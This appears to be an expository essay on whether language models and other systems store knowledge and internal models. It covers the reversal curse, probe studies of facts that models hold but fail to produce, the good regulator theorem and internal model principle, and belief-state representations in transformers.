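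The usual explanation is that training on "A is B" requires a model to predict B from A but never A from B. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) recounts that, in a simplified one-layer model, this training strengthens the connection from A to B but not the one from B to A. The controlled experiments in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) also suggest that the cause is word order rather than a failure to understand inverse relations.

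The box that squares the time and multiplies by 4.9 has a similar limitation, because it turns times into distances but not the reverse. A user could still find how long a stone takes to fall 44.1 metres by entering different times until the box gave 44.1.

Language models may sometimes store a fact but fail to recall it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. For facts it had stored, GPT-5 could answer 82.9% of questions in the original direction and 74% in reverse. Letting it reason before answering cut the gap from 9 percentage points to 2. In multiple-choice tests, reverse questions were no harder for any of the models. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have the association in both directions but fail to recall it in one. Multiple choice can't establish that, because a model asked which of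 four bands played its first gig at a certain club can check each band in the direction it learned.

Changes to training can also help. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on both ordinary text and reversed text with names kept intact, which greatly improved their answers to reverse questions. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) changed a small model's training data and raised its success on these questions from near zero to 50%.

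Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, examined what such remedies do inside a model. They trained models to fill in hidden words, and one model answered 86.4% of reverse questions about invented celebrities. Accuracy fell to zero when the training never hid the name that the reverse question asked for. Inside the successful models, the activity for a fact was not close to the activity for its reverse, and a simple probe found no consistent step from one to the other. Coda-Forno and colleagues infer that the models probably store two separate entries, though they allow that the probe could have missed a more complicated link. If their inference is right, the remedy adds a second stored fact without making the first one usable in both directions.

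*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) distinguishes between a fact being available in a model and reachable from a particular question. It also notes that reversal failures persist even in models that can use the words on both sides of a gap. The reversal curse is milder in strong models than it was in 2023, and there are ways to train around it, but it hasn't disappeared.

### Answers that a model never gives

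Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for facts that a model's internal activity reveals but its answers don't. They asked three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They collected 1,000 answers to each question and added the correct answer if it was missing.

One way to measure a model's knowledge of a fact is to pair each right answer with each wrong one and count how often the right answer gets the higher score. An *external* score uses only the probabilities that the model gives to words, such as the probability of producing the answer, or of responding "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. An *internal* score comes from a probe, trained on other questions, that estimates from the model's activity whether an answer is right.

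One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus (BMW makes an engine also called the B58). Pairing each of the two right answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. The right answer scored higher in three pairs by the probability of producing each answer, in five by the probability of "True", and in all eight by the probe. The model never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts.

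The internal scores were on average 40% higher than the best external ones. The gap was 57% for Google's Gemma model and 14% for Meta's Llama. On 7.2% of questions, the model gave no right answer in 1,000 attempts, even though the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one.

In these cases, the model partly retrieves the fact but fails to use it. Once someone supplies the answer "Volvo Buses", the model's activity reflects that it is correct, but this has too little effect on the model's output. The probe that reads the activity isn't part of the model. When Gekhman and colleagues let the probe choose among the 1,000 answers, accuracy rose from 21.2% to 23.7%, so the model and the probe together could use information that the model alone could not. Treating them as one system is much like treating Otto and his notebook as one system.

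A later study, *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), disputes how much of this knowledge is hidden. In its task, models judged whether something was valid. The gap between a model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" alone separated valid cases from invalid ones with a score of 0.887 to 0.980, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A probe raised the score by 0.076 for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, but by only 0.008 for one with 8 billion. The models gave wrong answers mainly because their cut-off between "yes" and "no" was in the wrong place, and adjusting a single number corrected the cut-off.

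The cut-off doesn't explain Gekhman and colleagues' result, since their external scores also ranked answers and needed no cut-off. A more serious problem is that ten superficial features of the answers did as well as probes or better on new data in the standard set-up, where models generate the answers. Features like these could account for some of the 40% gap. *LUMOS* (2026) adds that studies of this kind rarely check what the model saw in training.

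Giving models more time to answer provides better evidence of stored but inaccessible facts. Calderon and colleagues counted a fact as *encoded* if a model could supply it when given the passage it originally appeared in, and as *known* only if the model could answer four questions about it, two in each direction. GPT-5 and Gemini 3, among the strongest models at the time, encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them directly. In models built to reason before answering, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the encoded facts that they couldn't recall directly, but at most 20% of the facts that they hadn't encoded. The questions needed no chain of deduction, so the reasoning probably helped the models reach facts they already had.

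Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, found that some of the benefit of reasoning doesn't depend on its content. When they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated many times, its accuracy on one set of questions was 26.2%, compared with 20.6% without reasoning. Most of the remaining benefit came from the model writing down related facts, which made the right answer easier to reach. When those facts were false, the final answer was more likely to be false.

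### The forgotten name

Someone who can't recall a neighbour's name may sincerely say that she knows it. If she remembers it an hour later, we are inclined to agree that she knew it all along. Calderon and colleagues compare the facts that models recover by reasoning to names on the tip of the tongue. Perhaps, then, a system can know a fact that it fails to retrieve, and storing the fact is enough for knowing it.

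The first half of this is right, but the second doesn't follow. We believe her because she is likely to recall the name herself, perhaps by thinking of the street or the first letter. To show that storage is enough for knowledge, we would need a name that she could never recall, however she was prompted, but that a neuroscientist could read from the connections in her brain. Few people would say that she knows that name.

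Clark and Chalmers consider an intermediate case, Lucy, who has a poor connection to her own memory. They still say she believes the museum is on 53rd Street, as long as she can get at the information. They would be more reluctant to say so if she had to struggle, with mixed results, or needed a psychotherapist's help. Inga doesn't lose her belief whenever she falls asleep, either. A system can therefore know a fact it isn't retrieving, provided its own workings can retrieve it when it matters. The crew of the ship could break open the hatch and read about tides, but they would be learning about them rather than remembering.

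This makes knowledge a matter of degree, because a fact may be reachable from many cues or only a few. Calderon and colleagues count a fact as known only if a model answers all four questions correctly, which is a stricter standard than the one we apply to people. A listener who can name the composer of a tune, but can't recall the tune when she hears the composer's name, still knows who wrote it. The model that could recite biographies is much further from knowing where Anya works, because it needed almost the whole text as a cue.

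To know a law, a system must also be able to apply it to new cases. A model that could complete a textbook's statement of Newton's law only when given the sentences that precede it in the book would be like the box that contained only a slip of paper with the formula on it.

Flint's robot vacuum cleaner may know human psychology even if it has never acted on that knowledge, because what matters is whether it could act on it. A few poor answers to its owner's questions wouldn't rule this out, because Gemini 2.5 Flash also gave poor answers until it had more time and a meaningless phrase to repeat.

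## Whether a good controller must contain a model

The argument for a smaller model inside the system also depends on the premise that success requires a model. Control is a good test case for this premise because engineers have theorems about it. A *regulator*, or controller, is a system that acts to keep some outcome within a desired range, as a thermostat does with room temperature.

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, argued that good regulation requires a model of the system being regulated. Engineers already built models of systems they wanted to control, such as the air traffic around New York, but they saw this as one method among several. Conant and Ashby also concluded that the brain, which regulates an animal's chances of survival, must learn by forming models of its environment if it is to do this successfully and efficiently.

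### The good regulator theorem

The theorem involves three variables: the state S of the system being regulated, the regulator's response R, and the outcome Z, which depends only on S and R. Each state has a fixed probability, and a regulator is described by the probability of each response in each state. Conant and Ashby measure success by the entropy of the outcome, H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z), the average uncertainty about Z in bits. An *optimal* regulator makes H(Z) as small as possible.

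According to the theorem, the simplest optimal regulator follows a function h that assigns exactly one response to each state of the system. Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model of the system because h maps the system's states to the regulator's actions.

Suppose a dial has four positions, numbered 0 to 3. It starts at a random position S, with each position equally likely, and the regulator then turns it R places. The outcome is the final position, Z = (S + R) mod 4, where "mod 4" means that the dial goes from 3 back to 0. If the regulator does nothing, all four outcomes are equally likely and the entropy of Z is 2 bits. If it turns the dial back S places (R = −S), the dial always ends at 0 and the entropy is 0 bits.

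In this case, every optimal regulator is a function of S. An entropy of 0 means that the dial always ends at the same position c, and for each S only the response c − S takes it there. The position doesn't have to be a good one. If 0 stands for a safe landing and 2 for a crash, a regulator that always moves the dial to 2 is optimal even though it crashes every aircraft.

The general proof uses the fact that entropy falls when the probabilities of two outcomes become more unequal. Suppose the regulator responds with −S except when S is 0, when it chooses 0 or 1 by a coin toss. The dial then ends at 0 seven times out of eight and at 1 otherwise, which gives an entropy of 0.54 bits. Shifting probability to the more common outcome lowers the entropy, and always choosing 0 in that state reduces it to zero. The same improvement is possible whenever a regulator gives one state two responses that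 lead to different outcomes. So all the responses that an optimal regulator gives to a state must lead to the same outcome. Conant and Ashby then keep one response for each state and drop the others, which leaves the outcomes unchanged and makes the response a function of S.

That last step doesn't justify the word "every" in the title. Suppose Z now records only whether (S + R) mod 4 is at least 2. The responses −S and 1 − S take the dial to 0 and 1, which count as the same outcome. A regulator that chooses between these responses by coin toss keeps the entropy of Z at 0, so it is optimal. But it isn't a function of S, because someone who knows S still has one bit of uncertainty about R. The proof therefore shows only that *some* optimal regulator is a function of S.

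Conant and Ashby acknowledged this and replied that the optimal regulators that aren't models are all unnecessarily complex. However, "complex" here means only that the regulator's response is partly random. Thobani points out in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* that a regulator without noise could take more work to design than one with some.

A more serious problem is that the theorem requires very little of a model. The function h can discard any amount of information about S. With the second outcome, for example, the regulator can respond with 0 when S is 0 or 1, and with 2 when S is 2 or 3, so its response carries one bit of information about S instead of two. Thobani describes a golf putter whose angle carries no information about where the hole is. The ground slopes so that the ball ends up in the hole whatever the angle of the putter. The simplest regulator keeps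 the putter at one arbitrary angle, say 63 degrees. A constant is a function of anything, so under the theorem the putter counts as a model of where the hole is.

The theorem also doesn't specify what happens inside a regulator. The function h is a *policy*, a rule that assigns an action to each situation, and the proof assumes that the regulator can respond to S directly. A device that received S and passed it on unchanged would satisfy the definition of a model.

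### Keeping information for an unknown task

In 2021, John Wentworth proposed a repair that replaced entropy with expected utility, an average of how good the outcomes are, so that a reliable crash no longer counts as success. He also let the regulator see only some evidence about S. If two pieces of evidence support the same probabilities for the states, the regulator faces the same decision in both cases, and the simplest optimal regulator responds to both in the same way. It therefore behaves *as if* it first calculated the probabilities and then discarded the evidence, though it might get the same results in some other way.

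Wentworth added a bottleneck to show that a regulator must contain a model. The regulator receives the evidence, keeps a summary and loses the rest. It receives its task only after that, and must choose a response using only the summary and the task.

Suppose a pilot takes soundings around a sandbar in spring and has room for one short note about which side the channel is on. She won't learn which ship she will guide until summer. If every ship should take the likelier side, the note "north" is enough, whether she is 60% or 90% sure. But if one of the ships is so valuable that it should wait for new soundings unless she is at least 80% sure, she needs different notes for 60% and 90%. If enough ships have different thresholds, she needs a different note for every probability.

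Wentworth requires the tasks to be varied enough that whenever two pieces of evidence support different probabilities for the states, the best response differs in at least one possible task. An optimal regulator must then summarize the two pieces of evidence differently. If it also keeps as little information as possible, it uses the same summary for all evidence that supports the same probabilities. The summaries therefore correspond one to one with probability distributions over the system's states. Later theorems also use variety in an agent's goals to recover a model from its policy.

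This is a much better reason to speak of an internal model, because the summary is inside the regulator and the regulator depends on it. But the result assumes perfect performance and minimal memory. If memory need not be minimal, a pilot with a large enough notebook could copy out all her soundings and put off summarizing them.

The summary also describes the state of the world, which is not the same as a law. A law that holds in every case does not have to appear in the summary, because the regulator's fixed way of responding can reflect it.

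### Cancelling a current that nobody has measured

Conant and Ashby considered regulation by error primitive, because a regulator that waits for an error before correcting it can never remove all variation from the outcome. For example, a cow's brain increases heat production when the blood gets colder, but the blood has to get colder first. If icy air blows past the cow, however, its skin detects the cold and the blood warms without cooling first. Control engineers still rely on regulation by error, and they have their own theorem about the models it needs.

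Suppose a ship is x metres off course. Each minute, the helm moves it by u metres and a current moves it by d metres, so its position a minute later is

x′ = x + u + d.

The current is constant, but nobody on board knows how strong it is.

A simple controller corrects half the error each minute, so u = −0.5x. If the current is 2 metres a minute and the ship starts on course, the error grows to 2, then 3, then 3.5, and settles at 4. There the correction of −2 exactly cancels the current, but the controller makes that correction only because the ship is 4 metres off course. Correcting the whole error each minute, with u = −x, would leave the ship 2 metres off. No correction proportional to the error can hold the error at 0, because the correction would then be 0 too.

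Now let the controller keep a running sum of its past errors, z, and use it in steering:

z′ = z + x, and u = −0.5x − 0.1z.

The error reaches 3.3 metres in the third minute, falls below half a metre by the tenth, and eventually settles at 0, with z at 20. The system can come to rest only there, because the running sum stops changing only when x is 0, and x stays at 0 only if 0.1z equals the current of 2.

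If the current strengthens to 3, the same controller brings the ship back on course with z at 30. A controller with a fixed correction for the original current, u = −0.5x − 2, would settle 2 metres off. The fixed correction stores a fact about one current, while the running sum adapts to any constant current. Once the error is 0, the running sum stays constant, following the rule z′ = z, which has the same form as the law of the current, d′ = d. So the value of z represents the strength of the current, and the rule for z represents how the current changes over time.

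A different kind of current requires a different model. If the current grows by 0.1 each minute, z has to grow by 1 each minute to keep up, which happens only if the ship stays 1 metre off course. A second running sum, suitably tuned, removes that error. For a tidal current that rises and falls, the controller needs a part that oscillates at the frequency of the tide, like the parts of Lord Kelvin's tide predictor.

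### The internal model principle

Francis and Wonham (1975), in *The internal model principle for linear multivariable regulators*, proved that a large class of controllers must contain a model. Their theorem covers linear systems, in which effects add up and scale in proportion to their causes, and applies to regulators that keep working when the system's parameters change slightly. Such a regulator needs feedback from the quantity it regulates, and its feedback loop must contain a model of how the signals that it has to follow or cancel change over time.

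The condition about slight changes is essential. A ship with a current meter could subtract the meter's reading from its correction and hold its course without a running sum. Conant and Ashby preferred this kind of regulation because it responds to the cause before there is an error. But if the meter reads 10% too low, the ship settles 0.4 metres off course. With a running sum, if the helm has 20% less effect than the designer assumed, z settles at 25 instead of 20 and the error still goes to 0. Engineers have long used running sums for this reason, as the "integrator" in the common PID controller.

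Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, extends the principle to systems that need not be linear. He quotes the Mississippi river pilot who taught the young Mark Twain to steer by the shape of the river in his head and ignore the one before his eyes. Wonham makes four assumptions:

- The whole system settles into a condition in which the state of the outside world determines the state of everything else.
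- The controller succeeds, so the error eventually stays at 0.
- While the error is 0, the controller's next state depends only on its present state.
- Someone who watched the controller's states for long enough could work out what state the outside world was in at the start.

Suppose that, once the system has settled, two different states of the outside world occurred with the same controller state. By the third assumption, the controller would go through the same sequence of states in both cases. Nobody could then tell the two cases apart by watching the controller, which contradicts the fourth assumption. So every state of the outside world has its own controller state, and the two change in step.

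Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, question the first and third assumptions. If random waves jostle the ship and the aim is to stay within a metre of its course, the controller has to keep reacting to the waves even while it is succeeding, so it can't run on its own, as the third assumption requires it to. They also find the first assumption, that the outside world determines everything else, hard to justify. Without that assumption, they can still prove that the controller models something, but what it models is the whole system, including the controller. They add that the "model" in these theorems is a mathematical map that a theorist draws between two systems from outside, not a mechanism in the controller.

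### Running sums in bacteria

Bacteria seem to use running sums too. When the concentration of an attractive chemical suddenly rises, signalling inside the bacterium *E. coli* changes briefly, then returns to its earlier level even though the concentration stays high. Biologists call this *perfect adaptation*. It lets the cell respond to the next change, whatever the background level. The adaptation remains precise even after large changes in the amounts of the proteins involved.

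In *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control*, Yi, Huang and colleagues (2000) showed that a leading model of this network contains *integral feedback*, the continuous version of the ship's running sum. They argued that robust perfect adaptation requires some form of integral feedback. *Dynamic response phenotypes and model discrimination in systems and synthetic biology* (2025) still uses *E. coli* as a standard example of this kind of control.

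Sontag's *Adaptation and Regulation with Signal Detection Implies Internal Model* identifies the running sum in one set of equations for the bacterium as the total concentration of receptors, which changes at a rate equal to the gap between the cell's activity and its normal level. Sontag also proves a general theorem that doesn't require dividing the cell into a controller and a thing controlled. Under some technical conditions, a system that adapts to a class of inputs must contain a part that can generate those inputs. One of the conditions is that the output must respond to sudden changes. Without it, a dead cell would be a counterexample, because its output always stays at the normal level and would therefore count as adapting.

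The part that does the summing can be hard to find. Shoval, Alon and Sontag (2010), in *Symmetry invariance for adapting biological systems*, discuss circuits in which an input promotes a response and also suppresses it through an intermediate substance. In a simple version with all constants set to 1, the intermediate x changes at rate u − x and the response y at rate u − xy, where u is the input. For any constant input, x settles at u and y settles at 1, so the response adapts perfectly. The difference x − y changes at rate x(y − 1), so it accumulates the departures of y from 1, with more weight when x is large. Neither x nor y is a running sum on its own, so someone who measured them separately could easily miss it.

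If the bacterium's running sum encodes a law, the law is that the background concentration stays constant. This law is very easy to model, since a pebble's position also stays constant when nothing disturbs it.

### A spring and a rock that meet the definition

Thobani argues that too many things qualify as models under the internal model principle, as they do under the good regulator theorem. In the first example, the controller is a bicycle's suspension spring and the outside world is the ground under the front wheel. The ground's state consists of its height and the next change in height. Thobani supposes that the ground levels out, with each change half the size of the last until the changes stop. Regulation is perfect when the frame stops moving up or down. Each ground height produces a different spring length, so the spring's states follow the ground's, and all four of Wonham's assumptions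 hold.

Yet the spring matches the ground only because the ground is pushing on it at every moment. It doesn't predict the ground, and a detached spring couldn't be used to work out what comes next. One could also object that the spring isn't regulating anything here. A bicycle with a rigid fork would do just as well by the same standard, because its frame would also stop moving once the ground was level. The example still satisfies the definition, which is all Thobani needs.

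A defender of the principle could add the condition that the outside world must not act on the controller while regulation is perfect. Thobani replies with the example of a rock on a beach where high and low waves alternate. The first wave moves the rock permanently, up the beach if the wave is high and down to the seabed if it is low. The rock also contains a clock, a regular pattern of radiation that ticks once per wave. If the first wave arrives at tick 0, the present wave is high when the rock is on the beach and the tick is even, or when the rock is on the seabed and the tick is odd. If we group the rock's states this way, the groups match the waves forever, although the waves no longer affect the rock.

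The rock does nothing with this match. Thobani also doubts that a person could use it, because each group contains an endless list of clock readings. That reason isn't convincing for these waves, since "odd" and "even" are easy to tell apart, but it is more convincing for waves with a complicated pattern. To say which group the rock was in, a person would have to calculate the present wave from the first wave and the time, which would require already knowing the law of the waves. The rock would supply only the first wave and the time. As in Newman's objection, a match means little if we are free to choose the relations that produce it.

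Thobani proposes that a genuine model must make predictions that an agent can use, and that the match between model and target must help explain the agent's success. The ship's running sum does fairly well on this test. It cancels the current because its value matches the current's strength, and if someone resets it from 20 to 0, the ship drifts off course until the sum builds up again. If the position sensor sticks at 0 once the ship is on course, the controller keeps making the right correction without fresh information for as long as the current stays the same. So some controllers do have genuine models, but the internal model principle doesn't prove this, because its definition also includes the rock.

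### Beliefs that an observer can attribute

Researchers in artificial life have built many agents that perform tasks with no apparent model, and some roboticists have argued against models altogether. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove that every good regulator has a model in a certain sense, but accept that the model may be trivial.

They describe an agent and its environment as two systems that change in steps. At each step, the agent's state determines its action, the environment changes and sends back a signal, and the agent's state changes in response. Nothing is random, and the agent may be unable to observe the whole environment. They then define two sets of combinations, each made up of an agent state and an environment state:

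- The *good set* contains every combination that counts as success.
- A *regulating set* is a non-empty part of the good set that the two systems never leave once they are in it.

An agent is a good regulator if it has a regulating set. This requirement is weak because the agent has to succeed only when it starts from a suitable combination.

Consider a heater that is either on or off, in a room whose temperature is a whole number of degrees. At each step, the room warms by one degree if the heater is on and cools by one degree if it is off. A sensor then signals "cold" at 19 degrees or below, "hot" at 21 or above, and nothing at 20. The heater switches on at "cold", switches off at "hot", and otherwise stays as it is. Success means keeping the temperature from 19 to 21 degrees, inclusive. If the heater is on at 19 degrees, it will next be on at 20, then off at 21, off at 20, and on at 19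 again. These four combinations of heater state and temperature are a regulating set.

The *belief map* assigns to each state of the agent all the environment states that occur with it in the regulating set. If K is the regulating set, the belief for agent state a is

B(a) = {e : (a, e) is in K}.

When the heater is on, its "belief" is that the room is at 19 or 20 degrees. When it is off, its belief is that the room is at 20 or 21.

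To count as beliefs, these have to change in a reasonable way. Someone who knew only that the heater was on and the room was at 19 or 20 degrees could infer that it would next be at 20 or 21. If the sensor then signalled "hot", they could conclude that it was at 21. The heater then switches off, and its new belief is "20 or 21". This is vaguer than it could be, but Virgo and colleagues allow an agent to forget things, as long as its new belief includes every possibility that a perfect reasoner, starting from the old belief, would still consider open.

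The theorem is that an agent is a good regulator exactly when an observer can attribute to it beliefs that meet three conditions. The beliefs must change consistently in the way just described, every environment state the agent considers possible must count as success, and at least one agent state must have a belief that isn't empty. The proof matches these conditions with the three parts of the definition of a regulating set.

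The main step concerns consistency. Take any agent state a and any environment state e in B(a). By definition, the combination (a, e) is in K. If the two systems never leave K, the next combination is in K too, so the new environment state belongs to the belief for the new agent state, as consistency requires. Conversely, if the beliefs always change consistently, no combination in K can lead to one outside it.

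The other two steps are easier. K lies within the good set exactly when every environment state the agent considers possible counts as success. K is non-empty exactly when at least one of the beliefs is non-empty.

The theorem doesn't require the agent to be optimal or as simple as possible, or to run on its own once it has succeeded. The thermostat depends on the sensor at every step, so it doesn't satisfy Wonham's third assumption. Baltieri and colleagues had already shown that models in the older sense also give rise to beliefs, but only beliefs that never overlap and that incoming signals don't affect. The thermostat's two beliefs overlap at 20 degrees, and it needs the signals to switch between them.

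### The doorstop and the detective

Virgo and colleagues use a doorstop to illustrate how trivial a model can be. For the task of holding a door open, the doorstop has only one state, so it has only one belief, which covers all the conditions in the regulating set and never changes. Describing every draught and floor surface that the doorstop can cope with might take pages, but the doorstop contains none of that detail. The golf putter's model is also trivial, since the putter stays at 63 degrees wherever the hole is.

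As a detective questions witnesses and finds clues, her state changes, and so does the set of suspects she considers possible. If she must name the culprit from eight suspects, she has to end up in a different state for each possible culprit. A doorstop has too few states for that. The thermostat falls between the doorstop and the detective, because it has two states and the beliefs assigned to them differ but overlap.

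Virgo and colleagues suggest that a model is less trivial the more "intertwined" an agent is with its environment, but they don't say how to measure this. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's method of scrambling the connection between a system and its environment might help. If we switch the heater off when the room is at 19 degrees, the temperature falls to 18 and the thermostat has failed. We can't do the same to the doorstop, because it has only one state.

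### The observer's share

The drawback of this approach is that the model depends partly on the observer, who has to decide where the agent ends and the environment begins, what counts as success, and which regulating set to use. Suppose the thermostat's owner is happy with anything from 18 to 22 degrees. The four combinations are still a regulating set, but so is a larger set of eight. Under the smaller set, "on" means that the room is at 19 or 20 degrees, while under the larger one it means anywhere from 18 to 21. The heater and the room work the same way in both cases, so nothing about them determines which belief is right.

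But the choice isn't arbitrary. Nobody could take "on" to mean that the room is at exactly 19 degrees, because one step later the heater would still be on and the room would be at 20. Virgo and colleagues compare their view to that of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who holds that treating something as an agent is a stance we can take towards it. They consider the patterns that make an interpretation possible to be real features of the system, even though the observer chooses among the interpretations.

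But an agent can have a model in this sense without encoding any law. To check the thermostat's beliefs, we used the rule that the room warms by one degree per step when the heater is on. The rule was part of our description of the room, and no part of the thermostat stands for it. The thermostat's two states change as the beliefs of someone who knew the rule might change, so in Quine's terms the rule fits the thermostat without guiding it.

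The ship's controller comes closer to encoding a law, since its running sum stands for the current and the steering depends on that sum. But the only law it could be said to encode is that the current stays the same, so it could not be used to predict when the tide will turn.

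## The least a system must keep to predict its environment

While the current stays constant, the ship's controller needs to store only one number, its running sum. A system that predicts its environment also has limited memory and can't keep everything it has observed. Which differences between one past and another can it forget without predicting less well? Goals can also force an agent to keep a model, but this section covers only what prediction requires.

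A predictor loses nothing by treating two pasts as the same if they give the same probabilities for every possible future. If they give different probabilities for any future, a perfect predictor has to keep them apart. The physicists James Crutchfield and Karl Young built a theory on this rule in 1989. It sorts pasts into groups called *causal states*, so that pasts h and h′ are in the same causal state exactly when

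P(w | h) = P(w | h′) for every sequence w of future symbols, however long.

The name is a little misleading, since the rule groups pasts by what they predict and ignores what causes what.

A predictor that remembers only its causal state can update it without looking back. Suppose h and h′ are in the same state and the same symbol x comes next. The probability of x followed by w is

P(xw | h) = P(x | h) × P(w | hx).

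The left side and the first factor on the right are the same for h′, so the last factor must be the same too. The two lengthened pasts are therefore in the same causal state. A coarser memory would not be enough, because merging two causal states would give the wrong probability for some future.

### A source that never emits two 0s in a row

Suppose a source emits a 0 or a 1 at each step. After a 1, either symbol is equally likely, and after a 0 the next symbol is always 1. The source therefore never emits two 0s in a row, so only 144 of the 1,024 strings of ten symbols are possible pasts. Of these, 89 end in 1 and 55 end in 0. The last symbol alone determines the probabilities for everything that follows, so the 144 pasts fall into just two causal states.

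Some pasts are more likely than others, so counting pasts doesn't give the probabilities of the two states. For example, the past 0101010101 has a probability of 1/48, while ten 1s in a row have a probability of 1/768. To find the state probabilities, let p be the long-run share of 1s. A 0 can only follow a 1, and half of all 1s are followed by a 0, so the share of 0s is p/2. The two shares add up to 1, so p is 2/3. The states therefore have probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, and remembering which one applies takes H(1/3), or about 0.92 bits. A full record of the last ten symbols would take about 6.9 bits on average.

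A predictor with no memory would assign a probability of 1/3 to a 0 at every step, and its uncertainty about the next symbol would be 0.92 bits. With the memory, the uncertainty is 1 bit after a 1 and 0 bits after a 0, or 0.67 bits on average. So 0.92 bits of memory reduce the uncertainty by only 0.25 bits per symbol. The mutual information between this source's past and its future is also 0.25 bits. A perfect predictor can therefore need to store more bits than the past and the future share.

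This source's law is that a 1 follows every 0. As with the pilot's notes about the sandbar, the memory needn't contain the law, because how the predictor turns the remembered symbol into a forecast can reflect it. The theory doesn't settle whether the predictor encodes the law or merely obeys it.

An example from *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) shows why the merging rule covers every future and not just the next symbol. A source repeats a 0, a 1 and then a random symbol, and an observer starts watching at an unknown point. Whether the first two symbols are 01 or 10, the next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But after 01, the observer knows that the random symbol is next and that a 0 will follow it. After 10, the chance of a 0 two steps ahead is only 1/4. Merging these pasts would therefore make predictions two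 steps ahead less accurate, even though it wouldn't affect the prediction of the next symbol.

### When the state of the source is hidden

In both examples, a few symbols are enough to reveal what the source will do next. For many other sources, no number of symbols is enough. Suppose a sandbar has three channels, A, B and C, only one of which is safe. Each day the safe channel stays where it was with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the others with probability 0.05. A lookout then names the safe channel with probability 0.85 and each of the others with probability 0.075. A pilot who hears only these reports can never be certain which channel is safe. To predict the reports as well as possible, she has to keep the probability that each channel is safe. This set of probabilities is her *belief state*.

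If b(i) is her probability for channel i, then after report x her new probability for channel j is

b′(j) = P(x | j) × Σᵢ P(j | i) b(i), divided by the total for all three channels.

She starts with a probability of 1/3 for each channel. The first report is "A", which changes the probabilities to 0.85, 0.075 and 0.075. The next day, she first allows for the chance that the channel has moved, which gives 0.773, 0.114 and 0.114. That day's report is "B", so she multiplies these by 0.075, 0.85 and 0.075 to get 0.058, 0.097 and 0.009, then divides by their total to get 0.36, 0.59 and 0.05.

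If the reports had come in the opposite order, she would have ended with 0.59, 0.36 and 0.05. The order matters because the channel may have moved since the older report. Longer histories keep producing new beliefs, and any two different beliefs give different odds for the next report, so she can't merge any of them. A perfect predictor of a source with three hidden states can therefore need infinitely many states. Shai and colleagues write that the mechanism needed to generate data is typically much smaller than the one needed to predict it. The pilot could round her probabilities to two decimal places and lose very little accuracy.

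### Beliefs inside small transformers

The numbers in the pilot's problem come from a source called Mess3, which Shai and colleagues used to train a small transformer. The transformer had four layers, used 64 numbers at each position and took at most ten letters as input. They trained it only to predict the next letter and never gave it the hidden states.

Each sequence of letters has one correct belief, which we can draw as a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty about A, B or C. The points form a fractal. A linear probe that read the network's 64 numbers reproduced this fractal with a mean squared error of 0.0004, which is a typical error of about 0.02 in a probability. The probe also worked on sequences left out of its training. When the researchers shuffled the beliefs among the sequences, the probe placed every point near the centre of the triangle, so the probe had not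 imposed the pattern on the data.

With Mess3, however, the odds for the next letter determine the belief, so a network that tracked only those odds would have passed the same test. A second source emits two random bits and then a third, which is 1 if the first two differ. An observer can be in 36 different belief states, many of which give the same odds for the next bit. The distances between beliefs in the network's activity matched the distances between the true beliefs with an R² of 0.95 (where 1 is a perfect match), but matched the differences in next-bit odds with an R² of only 0.31. The network had kept distinctions that matter only for predicting later bits. The probe had to read all the layers together to find them, because no single layer contained the whole pattern.

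The pilot's method needs yesterday's belief to get today's, but a transformer processes all the letters in parallel, so it was unclear how a transformer computes these beliefs. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) analyzes one-layer networks trained on versions of Mess3. The attention mechanism, which lets each position draw on earlier ones, adds a separate correction for each earlier letter as if that letter were the only evidence. In one network, each step back in time multiplied a letter's influence by 0.55. These corrections produce a fractal visibly different from the correct one, and the next stage of the network turns it into something close to the correct beliefs.

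A joint belief about several things can take many more numbers to store than a separate belief about each. For five hidden sources that each take two numbers to track, a joint belief takes 242 numbers, while five separate beliefs take ten. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, found that about 11 dimensions contained 95% of the variation in a trained network's activity, although it had room for many more. They then added noise that linked the observer's beliefs about the five sources, so that separate beliefs lost information. The networks still learned separate beliefs early in training, and only later used more dimensions to recover the lost information. They seem to have a built-in tendency to represent the world as separate parts, even when this makes their predictions less accurate.

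Finding beliefs in a network with a probe does not show that the network uses them. In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does. They trained transformers on the behaviour of two simulated agents that respond to each other, and found a separate belief about each agent, with an R² of at least 0.992. They then replaced the belief about one agent with the one a different history would have produced. The network's prediction moved about 98% of the way to what a perfect reasoner would have predicted from the altered beliefs. This kind of steering did not work for some of the other data sources they tried.

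### Larger models and ordinary text

In these experiments, the researchers designed the source and trained a network only on its output. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) instead reports experiments on six existing language models, with 20,000 letters from a hidden source in the prompt. Across 40 sources, probes recovered the correct beliefs with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99. Inserting a different belief into the models' activity moved their predictions towards those the belief implied, while inserting a random one did not.

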